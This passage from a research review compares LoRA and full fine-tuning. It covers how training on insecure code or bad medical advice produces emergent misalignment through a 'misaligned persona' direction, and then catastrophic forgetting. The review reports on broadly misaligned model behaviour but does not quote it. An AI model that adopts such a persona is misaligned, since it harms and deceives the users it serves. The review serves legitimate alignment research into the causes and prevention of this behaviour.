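| 64 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.1 | 8.1 | 0.155 |
| 64 | 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 | 3.1 | 0.145 |
| 64 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.6 | 1.7 | 0.142 |

Drake and Eberstadt had predicted that rank 1 would spread more misalignment than rank 64 at every learning rate. It did at the two higher rates, but at the lowest, the rank-1 adapter learned nothing and rank 64 produced more misalignment. Changing the learning rate alone also cut the rank-64 model's misalignment from 5.1 to 0.6 percent. Every rank-64 run fit the data better than every rank-1 run, so they describe the pattern as a combined effect of rank and learning rate.

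The main comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning has a similar weakness, because it used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for LoRA and 2 × 10⁻⁵ for full fine-tuning. To check whether different training software caused the gap in results, the researchers ran LoRA through the full fine-tuning script with the same optimizer and a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. LoRA still gave 3.50 percent misaligned answers, compared with 0.12 percent for full fine-tuning. They also tried full fine-tuning at other rates, with 800 answers per model.

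| Learning rate | Misaligned answers, insecure code | Misaligned answers, secure code | Coherent prose answers, insecure code | Final training loss, insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 6 | 2 | 196 | 0.159 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 7 | 1 | 429 | 0.178 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 | 2 | 87 | 0.202 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0.277 |

In full fine-tuning, the training loss rose with the learning rate, so the rate in the main comparison was probably too high. The model fit the training data best at the lowest rate tested, where 0.75 percent of its answers were misaligned. LoRA's 3.50 percent is still about five times as high, compared with nearly thirty times in the main comparison.

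Full fine-tuning also made the model answer ordinary questions in code. At the main learning rate, 702 of its 800 answers were code, which this metric can't count as misaligned. Restricting the comparison to coherent prose shrinks the gap further. At the lowest learning rate, 6 of the fully fine-tuned model's 196 prose answers (3.1 percent) were misaligned, compared with 6.1 percent for a rank-32 LoRA run. With so few answers, that difference could easily be due to chance. At 10⁻⁵, with more prose to judge, the rate was only 1.6 percent.

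To get more answers in prose, Drake and Eberstadt prompted a related model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, to reason before answering. This raised the share of prose answers to about 90 percent after full fine-tuning, and at most 1.8 percent of the coherent ones were misaligned. Answering in code therefore doesn't seem to hide a large amount of misalignment. LoRA probably spreads misalignment more than full fine-tuning in this setting, but the difference is probably smaller than the tenfold difference in the pooled rates.

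### Openly harmful training data

The insecure-code examples contain no stated harmful intention. Bad medical advice is more openly harmful, and the two methods gave similar results with the medical data. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of misaligned answers from one run.

| Training data | LoRA: base | LoRA: instruction-tuned | Full: base | Full: instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
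| Insecure code | 4.0 | 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Good medical advice | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Bad medical advice | 28.5 | 25.1 | 21.3 | 22.1 |

LoRA still produced slightly more misalignment than full fine-tuning. But two other full fine-tuning runs on the instruction-tuned model gave rates of 18.1 and 17.3 percent, so the rate varies by several points between seeds alone. Changing the data from code to medical advice affected misalignment far more than changing the method.

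The explicit harmfulness of the data doesn't fully explain the difference. Under full fine-tuning, training on risky financial advice produced 13.9 percent misaligned answers and training on extreme-sports advice produced 6.4 percent, although both datasets were independently rated as more explicitly harmful than the medical advice.

Fitting the data better can also have opposite effects on different datasets. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained several models with LoRA and found that misalignment usually rose as training loss fell. This happened in one of their main examples, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct trained on risky financial advice. But in the insecure-code experiments with rank-64 adapters, misalignment spread less as training loss fell.

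Superficial features of the data also matter. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) misaligned a 14-billion-parameter model by training it on risky financial advice, using both rank-1 and rank-32 LoRA. Further training on safe advice seemed to realign the model almost immediately and to prevent it from becoming misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and after the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. Drake and Eberstadt's main comparison avoids this particular problem because both methods used the same insecure answers.

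### Does a small update lack room?

Drake and Eberstadt explain their results by capacity, an idea tested earlier in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (Cundy, 2025). A pretrained model was trained on many texts by and about malicious people, so it may already have an internal direction for this kind of character, often called a misaligned persona. Strengthening that direction makes insecure code more likely, but it also affects the model's answers on other subjects. A solution specific to insecure code would change only how the model writes code.

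On this account, a low-rank update has too little capacity to learn the dedicated solution easily, so training uses the persona as a shortcut. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity, so the persona gives no further benefit. Bad medical advice is already closer to the persona, so learning it causes broad misalignment under either method.

There is good evidence that such directions exist and affect behavior. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* describes a direction taken from a model trained on medical advice with nine small adapters. Removing it from the activations of another model, trained on extreme-sports advice with 336 adapters, cut misaligned answers from 20.2 to 4.5 percent. Drake and Eberstadt removed a fully fine-tuned medical model's own direction and cut its misalignment from about 21 to 10 percent. Removing a code-trained model's direction from the medical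 model didn't help, so the directions aren't fully interchangeable.

The evidence is weaker that LoRA uses the persona and full fine-tuning doesn't. Drake and Eberstadt estimated the persona direction by subtracting average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned ones. They then took the cosine between this direction and the shift in the model's activations after training. A positive cosine means the model moved toward the persona. The table shows the cosines for the instruction-tuned model on two sets of test answers.

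| Test answers | Rank 1 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those used to find the direction | +0.17 | +0.11 | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| Independent answers | −0.03 | −0.04 | −0.08 | −0.21 |

On the original answers, LoRA moved toward the persona and full fine-tuning moved away. On the independent ones, every version moved away, including the rank-1 model that gave the most misaligned answers. The order stayed the same, so full fine-tuning moved furthest from the persona on both sets. But the independent result doesn't support a simple story in which LoRA misaligns this model by pushing it toward one persona direction. (In the base model, LoRA's shift was positive on both sets.)

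The evidence from weight updates has a similar problem. LoRA's update on insecure code was concentrated along the persona direction at 3.7 times the chance level, compared with 1.4 times for full fine-tuning. Drake and Eberstadt had predicted the same pattern for a persona vector built without any emergently misaligned model, but it didn't appear, and every value fell between 1.04 and 1.49. The original direction came from models trained with LoRA on insecure code, so some of the LoRA update's match with it may be specific to those models.

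Another test checked whether the persona is a shortcut. Moving the original model toward it lowered the loss on insecure code, with a slope of −0.52, compared with about zero for a random direction. But the slope was also −0.37 on secure code, so most of the benefit was not specific to insecure code. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, the slope was almost zero. Ranking four datasets by the size of this slope after full fine-tuning gave the same order as ranking them by misalignment rate, which would happen by chance one time in 24.

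### Update size, model size and rank

Update size, rather than capacity, might explain why full fine-tuning avoids misalignment. If the reason is that full fine-tuning moves the weights further, then limiting that movement should cause misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by adding an L2 penalty for moving away from the original weights.

| Penalty strength | Misaligned answers (%) | Insecure code (%) |
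|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 9.9 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| 10⁻³ | 0.62 | 0.0 |
| 10⁻² | 1.12 | 0.0 |

Misalignment stayed near the background level, which Drake and Eberstadt take as evidence that the effect depends on the update's structure and not its size. The test supports this less strongly than they suggest, because even the mildest penalty removed most of the narrow behavior, and a model that hasn't learned to write insecure code has little to generalize from. A penalty weak enough to leave the narrow behavior intact would have been more informative.

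Misalignment never exceeded 0.75 percent at any saved checkpoint of the main full fine-tuning run, which rules out a misaligned phase that later disappeared in that run. Full fine-tuning also fit the data worse than LoRA, with a final loss of 0.20 to 0.22 in the same training script, compared with 0.16 to 0.17. This is some evidence against the capacity account, since a method with more room for a dedicated solution should fit the data at least as well. The high learning rate probably explains the poor fit, but it also means that the main comparison didn't show what full fine-tuning does with its extra capacity when it trains well.

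The account also fits the results from smaller models poorly. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, misalignment from insecure code stayed at or below about 2 percent at every LoRA rank, with no peak at rank 1. If lack of room were enough to cause misalignment, small models with low-rank updates should be the most affected. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the persona becomes a useful shortcut for learning insecure code only in larger models. At 7 billion parameters, moving the model toward the persona didn't lower the loss on the code. Their explanation fits the results, but it adds a condition to the account after the fact. Each of these smaller-model runs also used one seed and one learning rate.

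Insecure code also gave unclear results in a separate study at 14 billion parameters. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found misalignment in 1.8 to 5.2 percent of answers after training on insecure code, and in 4.5 to 8.0 percent after training on the same code presented as educational. The educational control removed most of the effect in Betley and colleagues' experiments but didn't remove it here.

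Cundy's earlier experiment found a different relationship with rank. It covered 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds each, on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Misalignment was low at the smallest ranks, peaked at a rank of about 50, then fell. Cundy had predicted this shape, because very small adapters can't learn the task and very large ones approach full fine-tuning. But the peak was only about 2 percent, most of it came from two of the questions, and some misalignment remained at the highest ranks.

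The two studies may not conflict. In Drake and Eberstadt's sweep, rank-1 adapters produced the most misalignment at one learning rate and none at a lower one, while rank-64 adapters produced more at the lower rate. Which rank produces the most misalignment probably depends on how strongly the adapter trains, so neither study identifies a rank that would be dangerous in other setups.

### A narrow solution exists, but training prefers a broad one

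Soligo and colleagues show that, for medical advice, a small update can learn the narrow task alone. Under the strongest version of the capacity account, this would be impossible. They first trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The trained model gave bad advice on about 60 percent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general ones.

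Mixing good advice on other subjects into the training data didn't separate bad medical advice from broad misalignment. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. Cutting that share to a twelfth eliminated the broad misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5 percent of the time.

A KL penalty applied to answers about other subjects, rather than to the training data, did keep the effect narrow. It held the model close to the original on those subjects while leaving its medical answers free to change. The model then gave bad medical advice up to 65 percent of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. This worked with rank-32 LoRA, rank-1 LoRA, and even a single trained vector added to the activations of one layer. That vector has only 5,120 numbers, so a narrow solution doesn't need many parameters.

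The penalty had to be strong. With a weaker one, the model could look narrowly misaligned, but scaling up its update brought the general misalignment back, because training had suppressed the broad solution without replacing it.

Soligo and colleagues then compared the narrow and general solutions in three ways:

- **Efficiency.** They rescaled each finished update to a range of sizes and measured the loss on the medical training data. The general solution reached a lower loss, and its best size was usually smaller.
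- **Stability.** They replaced an update x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is random noise perpendicular to x. At every noise level ε, the loss rose more for the narrow solution.
- **Effect on ordinary text.** For an update of a given size, the general solution changed the model's predictions on pretraining data more.

When training continued without the KL penalty, the narrow solution drifted back to the general one, both with LoRA and with the single vector.

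The general solution fits medical data better, even though both solutions give bad medical advice. One hypothesis is that a narrow model has to recognize which questions are medical, and cross-entropy loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose the general model gives each harmful answer a probability of 90 percent, for an average loss of 0.11. A narrow model that does the same on 95 percent of the questions, but mistakes the rest for non-medical ones and assigns the harmful answer only 1 percent on those, has an average loss of 0.33. Soligo and colleagues caution that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis and that they haven't tested whether the measures predict how other training will generalize.

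Changing the learning-rate schedule doesn't seem to be enough to find the narrow solution. Zhang and colleagues tried five schedules when fine-tuning with LoRA on risky financial advice, including ones that repeatedly raised and lowered the rate. None gave clearly better general behavior at the same or lower training loss.

These results suggest a weaker and more plausible version of the capacity account. A low-rank update can represent a narrow solution, at least for medical advice, but ordinary training may reach the broad one more easily. For insecure code, full fine-tuning may change which solution is easier to reach. Comparing LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same insecure code with Soligo and colleagues' three measures would test this directly, but they didn't make that comparison.

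### Blocking the persona during training

If training takes a shortcut through the persona, blocking that shortcut should lead to a different solution. Drake and Eberstadt tested this by fine-tuning on insecure code with rank-32 LoRA. They removed the persona direction from the activations in several late layers during training, then restored it for testing. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) had already used a similar method, concept-ablation fine-tuning, to reduce misalignment from insecure code about tenfold. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers for three seeds.

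| Direction removed during training | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 | 5.12 | 5.50 |
| Random | 4.38 | 4.50 | 6.00 |
| Persona | 1.62 | 0.75 | 1.12 |

Removing the persona direction cut misalignment by about two thirds or more, while removing a random direction did little. The model kept most of the narrow behavior, with 8.0 percent of its code insecure, compared with 10.4 percent in the random control. A rank-32 update could therefore learn the task with much less misalignment, which is further evidence against a strict lack of capacity as the explanation for the misalignment.

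A related intervention on medical advice increased misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt used full fine-tuning and subtracted a fixed amount of the persona direction from the activations during training. When they tested the models without the subtraction, average misalignment had risen from 19.2 to 28.4 percent at 32 billion parameters, and from 24.2 to 49.7 percent at 7 billion. Both increases appeared at all three seeds. Subtracting a random direction of the same size lowered misalignment instead.

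This is probably because the weights learn to compensate for the subtraction. Suppose fitting the medical data takes an activation of 3 along the persona direction. If the researchers subtract 2 during training, the weights have to supply 5, and all 5 remain when the subtraction stops. Kaczér and colleagues tested the reverse, adding an "evil" vector during training so that the weights had to supply less of it. This was very effective against emergent misalignment in supervised training, but it also reduced the narrow harmful behavior and could prevent learning in RL.

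Drake and Eberstadt attribute the opposite results to the data. They see the persona as an optional shortcut for insecure code but part of the solution for medical advice. However, the two experiments also used different interventions. Removing a direction sets its activation to zero regardless of what the weights produce, so training gains nothing by compensating at that layer, whereas subtracting a fixed amount encourages compensation. One experiment used only LoRA, while the other also used full fine-tuning. Running both interventions on both datasets with the same form of update would show which difference matters.

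Nadaf's results suggest that the type of intervention matters. Before any harmful training, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical answers as if a reckless or a careful speaker had written them, and used this to find a small set of persona directions. Removing these directions from the activations throughout LoRA training cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero. But the model also stopped learning the narrow behavior, so this doesn't show that the method can prevent broader misalignment while preserving the narrow behavior.

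Nadaf then applied the same restriction to the weight gradient instead of the activations, and it had no effect (26.6 percent misaligned answers, compared with 26.7). This may be partly because Adam rescales each entry of the gradient, which let updates leak into protected directions in Chavan and colleagues' experiments. Layers without the restriction could also have produced the same activations. Three attempts to remove the persona from the trained weights also failed. In the clearest case, further training rebuilt it almost entirely inside the directions that Nadaf had cleared.

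## Do explanations from weight geometry and curvature hold?

Researchers have proposed four factors that might explain why some updates cause more forgetting than others: how sensitive the model is to the weights that change, whether the update adds strong new directions, whether it preserves the singular values, and how much it overlaps with updates for other tasks. Each one predicts that a particular change to the weights or the training should reduce forgetting, so researchers can test it by making that change.

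### Curvature

As mentioned earlier, the KL divergence that a small update causes on reference prompts is about ½uᵀFu, where u is the list of all weight changes and F is the Fisher information. To see why, let p(y) be the original model's probability for answer y, and pᵤ(y) the probability after the update. For small u,

log pᵤ(y) ≈ log p(y) + g(y)ᵀu + ½uᵀH(y)u,

where g(y) holds the first derivatives of log p(y) with respect to the weights and H(y) holds the second derivatives. The KL divergence, with the original model first, is the average of log p(y) − log pᵤ(y) over the original model's own answers. It is therefore minus the average of the last two terms.

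Both averages follow from the fact that probabilities add up to 1. Differentiating Σp(y) = 1 once gives Σp(y)g(y) = 0, so the first-derivative term averages to zero. Differentiating again gives Σp(y)[H(y) + g(y)g(y)ᵀ] = 0. The average of H(y) is therefore −F, where F is the average of g(y)g(y)ᵀ, which leaves

KL ≈ ½uᵀFu.

Yang and colleagues use this expansion to justify the weighted penalty in their editing method, FisherEdit.

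A small example shows how much the direction of an update can matter. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and scores the first above the second by w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Both weights start at zero, so each answer has a probability of 50 percent. The reference inputs are (2, 0.2) and (2, −0.2), which occur equally often. F is a quarter of the average of xxᵀ, so F has 1 and 0.01 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

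Raising w₁ by 0.2 gives a divergence of ½ × 1 × 0.04 = 0.02, while raising w₂ by 0.2 gives ½ × 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0002. The updates have the same norm, but the first causes a hundred times as much divergence because w₁ multiplies much larger inputs.

The approximation can fail badly for larger updates. Suppose a model gives an answer a probability of 99.3 percent (a score difference of 5), and an update lowers that to 50 percent. The approximation gives a divergence of 0.08, but the true value is 0.65. When the probability is close to 100 percent, small changes to the scores barely affect it, so an estimate based on the curvature at that point is far too low for a large change.

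### Testing curvature with LaLoRA

If curvature matters, then holding back only the sensitive weights should reduce forgetting without blocking the new task. Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, tested this with a method called LaLoRA. It adds the penalty

λ Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²,

where θᵢ runs over the entries of LoRA's matrices A and B, and θᵢ⁰ is the starting value of each entry. Fᵢ is the squared gradient of the loss on general data, so it estimates the diagonal of F and ignores interactions between weights. The idea comes from elastic weight consolidation (EWC), a 2017 method for training one network on several tasks in a row.

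They trained Llama-3.2-3B on school mathematics with rank-16 LoRA. They measured old abilities with three tests of common sense and science, and estimated Fᵢ from one batch of data from each test. The table compares LaLoRA with a uniform L2 penalty, which treats all entries alike, at a weaker and a stronger setting. The scores are averages over three seeds.

| Method | Mathematics | Old abilities |
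|---|---|---|
| LoRA, no penalty | 24.8 | 60.9 |
| Uniform penalty, weaker | 24.8 | 63.3 |
| LaLoRA, weaker | 25.3 | 63.5 |
| Uniform penalty, stronger | 18.4 | 65.7 |
| LaLoRA, stronger | 24.0 | 64.9 |

At the weaker settings, LaLoRA and the uniform penalty did about equally well, so most of the benefit came from keeping the weights near their starting values. Curvature helped more at the stronger settings, where LaLoRA scored 0.8 points lower than the uniform penalty on the old abilities but 5.6 points higher on mathematics. The size of this advantage is uncertain because the mathematics scores varied a lot between seeds, with standard deviations of 3.6 points for the uniform penalty and 1.7 for LaLoRA.

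The penalty changed the weights as intended. Ordinary LoRA changed sensitive and insensitive weights by similar amounts, whereas LaLoRA hardly changed the most sensitive 10 percent. But MIGU, which uses the size of each layer's outputs instead of curvature to choose which weights to update, scored 25.3 on mathematics and 63.8 on old abilities. Curvature is therefore a useful guide to which weights to protect, but other guides can work about as well.

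Sliwa and colleagues estimated the curvature from the same three datasets they used to measure forgetting, which also favors LaLoRA. When they estimated it from only one dataset, the model still forgot less on the other two. But all three datasets test similar abilities, so this doesn't show that the protection would extend to programming or refusals.

LoRA's form gives LaLoRA's approximation another weakness. B starts at zero, so changing A alone has no effect on the output, and the gradient for every entry of A is zero. Applied strictly, the formula therefore leaves A unpenalized, but changes to A matter once B has grown. If an entry of A doubles during training, its contribution to the update doubles, and ½uᵀFu is four times what the penalty counted.

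Accounting for interactions between weights didn't improve the results. Sliwa and colleagues suggest this is partly because the more detailed estimate becomes much simpler when translated from A and B to the full weight matrix.

### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues offer an explanation specific to LoRA. They compared the strongest singular vectors of each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning, nearly every strong vector closely matched one of the originals. After LoRA, some of the strongest vectors, which they call intruder dimensions, matched none of the originals.

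A singular vector counts as an intruder if its cosine similarity with every original singular vector is below a chosen threshold. This is possible because a vector can have a small component along each of many directions. With 4,096 perpendicular directions, its similarity to each can be as low as 1/64.

A low-rank update can create an intruder by adding one strong new direction to a matrix. Llama 2-7B models trained with LoRA had intruders at ranks up to 256, but a rank-2,048 model trained on mathematics had none. In RoBERTa, training only LoRA's B matrix, with A frozen and all of A's singular values set to 1, sharply reduced the number of intruders. Multiplying two trained matrices seems to concentrate the update in a few strong directions.

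The rank correlation between the number of intruders and forgetting was 0.97 in RoBERTa models trained with rank-8 LoRA at several learning rates, and 0.59 in Llama 2. Neither model showed a significant correlation between the number of intruders and accuracy on the new task. The correlations with forgetting are weak evidence that intruders cause it, because a higher learning rate or longer training could increase both by making the whole update larger.

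Shuttleworth and colleagues therefore changed the intruders directly. In each matrix with intruders, they multiplied the strongest one's singular value by a factor λ and left the rest alone. The table shows the resulting percentage changes for Llama 2-7B in accuracy on the new task and in forgetting, measured as the rise in loss on general text.

| Training and rank | Accuracy, λ = 0.7 | Forgetting, λ = 0.7 | Accuracy, λ = 0.3 | Forgetting, λ = 0.3 |
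|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 16 | −2.7 | −28.2 | −15.0 | −46.5 |
| Mathematics, 64 | +0.3 | −14.2 | −5.8 | −29.1 |
| Mathematics, 256 | +0.5 | −15.5 | −0.1 | −33.3 |
| Code, 16 | −0.1 | −13.2 | −1.6 | −37.5 |
| Code, 64 | +0.3 | −4.3 | −5.0 | −12.7 |
| Code, 256 | −0.9 | −7.0 | −4.3 | −12.8 |

Shrinking the intruders reduced forgetting in every model, often with little loss of accuracy. Removing them almost completely could leave both forgetting and accuracy worse than shrinking them less. In a rank-1 RoBERTa model, forgetting fell by 14.5 percent at λ = 0.3 but only 13.3 percent at λ = 0.1, while the loss of accuracy grew from 8.3 to 18.7 percent. Intruders overlap slightly with the original directions, so removing them also disturbs those directions.

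As a control, the researchers shrank an original singular vector of similar strength in the RoBERTa models, and forgetting increased, so the benefit doesn't come from shrinking just any strong vector. But shrinking an original vector damages the pretrained weights, while shrinking an intruder partly undoes the fine-tuning. A more informative control would scale back the whole update by the same amount, since Huang and colleagues found that this also improves retention. The experiment shows that intruders cause some of LoRA's forgetting, but it doesn't show that they cause more than other changes of equal size.

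Intruders also can't explain why full fine-tuning forgets. In the same study, full fine-tuning produced almost no intruders among the strongest vectors, yet it forgot more than LoRA on all six classification tasks. Models trained with orthogonal fine-tuning (OFT) also forget, and they are an even clearer counterexample. OFT rotates a layer's inputs, which leaves the singular vectors on the output side unchanged. The study looks for intruders on that side, so an exact rotation can't produce any.

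### Preserved singular values

Huang and colleagues link OFT's good results in their benchmark to the fact that it preserves the singular values. They measured how much each method changed the strength of the original channels, and found large changes with PiSSA and a more orderly pattern with OFT. OFT also better preserved the relative positions of the model's internal representations of general test questions. OFT therefore changed the model differently, but these descriptive measurements don't show which difference protected its abilities.

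The explanation has the problem noted earlier, that small updates to large matrices hardly change the singular values anyway. An n-by-n update written in terms of the original singular vectors has n² entries. The n diagonal entries strengthen or weaken the original channels, and to a first approximation they are the changes in the singular values. The other entries mix the channels, which rotates the singular vectors.

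If a random update spreads its squared size evenly over all n² entries, 1/n of that squared size falls on the diagonal. The diagonal part is therefore 1/√n the size of the whole update, or 1/64 for n = 4,096. A random update that changes a matrix of this size by 1 percent changes its singular values by about 0.016 percent.

The additive update in the earlier two-by-two example has its only nonzero entry off the diagonal, so the singular values change only through higher-order effects. Their change is 12 percent of the update's size when the entry is 0.6 and 1.2 percent when it is 0.06.

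Li and colleagues found that LoRA training also nearly preserves the singular values of the weight matrices. In their largest Llama version, LoRA changed the weights by 3.7 percent but the singular values by only 0.13 percent. Rotating the inputs and outputs of the original matrices could therefore reproduce almost the entire update. The ratio was larger in one Qwen model trained with a very high learning rate, where the singular values changed by about a fifth as much as the weights.

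Preserving the weights' singular values didn't guarantee good retention with OFT. On Llama, OFT forgot twice as much with block size 64 as with 128, although both versions kept the singular values almost perfectly. The version with block size 64 also changed the weights more (by 6.6 percent, compared with 3.5 percent).

How well a method preserved the angles between neurons was no better at predicting side effects. In the largest Llama version, PiSSA disturbed these angles less than LoRA did but raised the loss more in every run.

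The most direct test of whether changed singular values cause forgetting is to restore the original ones. Li and colleagues did this in 108 trained language models, keeping the new singular vectors. Accuracy on the new task changed by at most 1.3 points. In the Llama models, restoring the values removed at most about 5 percent of any method's average forgetting, and in some cases slightly increased it.

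This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding that training without a correction toward exact rotations caused much more forgetting. The correction changes the path of training, so it can lead to a better rotation even if the final singular values hardly matter. In their experiments, converting to an exact rotation after training also recovered almost nothing.

### The strongest components

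Restoring the singular vectors had a much larger effect. Li and colleagues divided each matrix's components into thirds by their original strength, then restored the original vectors in one third at a time, using the original singular values throughout. The table shows the results for the largest Llama versions. Loss is in thousandths, and mathematics accuracy is in points.

| Method | Rise in loss from training | Change after restoring strongest third | Middle third | Weakest third | Accuracy change, strongest third |
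|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 49 | −25 | +16 | +1 | −27.4 |
| DoRA | 51 | −23 | +20 | +2 | −27.0 |
| PiSSA | 65 | −63 | +8 | +1 | −71.2 |
| MiLoRA | 94 | −49 | −11 | −27 | −5.8 |
| OFT | 37 | −34 | −15 | −5 | −19.0 |
| HRA | 99 | −89 | −31 | −11 | −11.1 |

For all six methods, restoring the strongest third reduced forgetting most. This held in 106 of the 108 models. The ordering persisted even in cases where restoring that third changed the weights less than restoring another, so the size of the change alone doesn't explain it.

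Li and colleagues also tried every combination of trained and original thirds. Putting the trained vectors into the strongest third always raised the loss, whether the other two thirds were trained or original. The effect of the middle third changed sign between combinations in 38 models, and the effect of the weakest third did so in 42. This is good causal evidence that changes to the strongest components produce much of the forgetting.

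The test is less informative when it also removes the new skill. PiSSA lost all of its mathematics accuracy, so the restoration had undone its training. The test is more informative on Qwen, where restoring the strongest third of an OFT model with block size 64 removed about 70 percent of its forgetting while its accuracy rose by 2.3 points. Most of the damage in that model was therefore unnecessary for the new task.

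Restoring the strongest components in the image generator also reduced changes to unrelated pictures more than restoring the others did. But all six methods share this pattern, so it doesn't by itself explain why one method forgets less than another.

### Angles between tasks

Another explanation concerns models that learn several tasks in a row. Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, relates forgetting to the smallest angle between the sets of directions in which two tasks push the weights. If g is the gradient of the old task's loss and H its matrix of second derivatives, an update u for the new task changes that loss by about

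gᵀu + ½uᵀHu.

The first term is zero when u is perpendicular to g. Forcing the tasks to use perpendicular directions should therefore reduce forgetting, particularly when those directions would otherwise overlap.

O-LoRA applies this idea by giving each new task directions perpendicular to those of earlier tasks. Steele compared it with ordinary LoRA, both at rank 8, on an image classifier that learned 100 categories in ten groups. Over five seeds, forgetting averaged 13.5 percent with ordinary LoRA and 12.9 percent with O-LoRA, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.73).

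This isn't strong evidence against the explanation, because O-LoRA barely changed the angle it was supposed to control, which averaged about 60 degrees with both methods. Results also varied so much between seeds that the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more.

Steele concludes that the tasks were already well separated and predicts that O-LoRA will help when tasks are naturally similar. The experiment didn't include similar tasks, since the angles between the tasks it tested ranged from 45 to 71 degrees. An angle of 60 degrees also leaves considerable overlap, because its cosine is 0.5.

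The theory itself has a more serious problem. In synthetic tasks, Steele fits the law

forgetting = 1.93 sin²θ − 0.07,

where θ is the smallest angle between two tasks. The fit is very close, with a correlation of 0.99, but it has forgetting increase as the tasks become more separate. That is the opposite of what the argument for O-LoRA requires. Steele acknowledges that the sign comes from the data, not the derivation, and suggests that more different tasks may also be easier to forget.

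The real image tasks show only a correlation between angle and forgetting, and its direction is unclear. Across pairs of tasks, greater separation went with less forgetting (a correlation of −0.51), but a layer-by-layer analysis gave a positive correlation of 0.53. Both estimates are very uncertain because they come from only eight to ten pairs.

The same experiment gives some support to the curvature explanation. Adding an EWC penalty to rank-8 LoRA reduced forgetting from 13.5 to 9.0 percent and raised final accuracy from 86.0 to 90.3 percent. But rank-4 LoRA without the penalty did about as well, with 8.6 percent forgetting and 90.2 percent accuracy, so curvature may not be the reason for the improvement.

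### Which explanations can be true together?

Curvature is the most general of these explanations and could account for why the strongest components matter. If ordinary inputs tend to align with a matrix's strongest input directions, changing the response to those directions will affect many outputs, just as changing w₁ did in the two-weight example. Li and colleagues didn't measure curvature, so this link is a hypothesis. To test it, researchers could make equally large changes to strong and weak components and check whether ½uᵀFu predicts the difference in damage.

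Intruders are among the strongest singular vectors of the trained matrix, so restoring the original strong vectors may remove the same damage as shrinking the intruders. If so, intruders would be one way LoRA disturbs important directions, while full fine-tuning and OFT disturb them in other ways.

Curvature can also explain why separating tasks sometimes works. F is built from gradients on individual examples, so an update u perpendicular to all of these gradients has uᵀFu = 0. Being perpendicular to an earlier update doesn't guarantee this. In the two-weight example, if a first task changes only w₂ and a second changes only w₁, their updates are perpendicular, but the second does a hundred times as much damage to the reference behavior as the first.

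Preserved singular values are the hardest explanation to defend, at least as an account of what damages a finished model, because forgetting hardly changed when researchers changed the singular values directly.

Curvature also helps explain why the KL forgetting law can hold in some experiments and fail in others, because F can differ between the new task's prompts and the old ones.

These experiments all measured forgetting, so they don't test the capacity account of emergent misalignment. Researchers could test it by training a model on insecure code with LoRA, then restoring its strongest original components or shrinking its intruders, and checking whether the broad misalignment disappears before the model stops writing insecure code.
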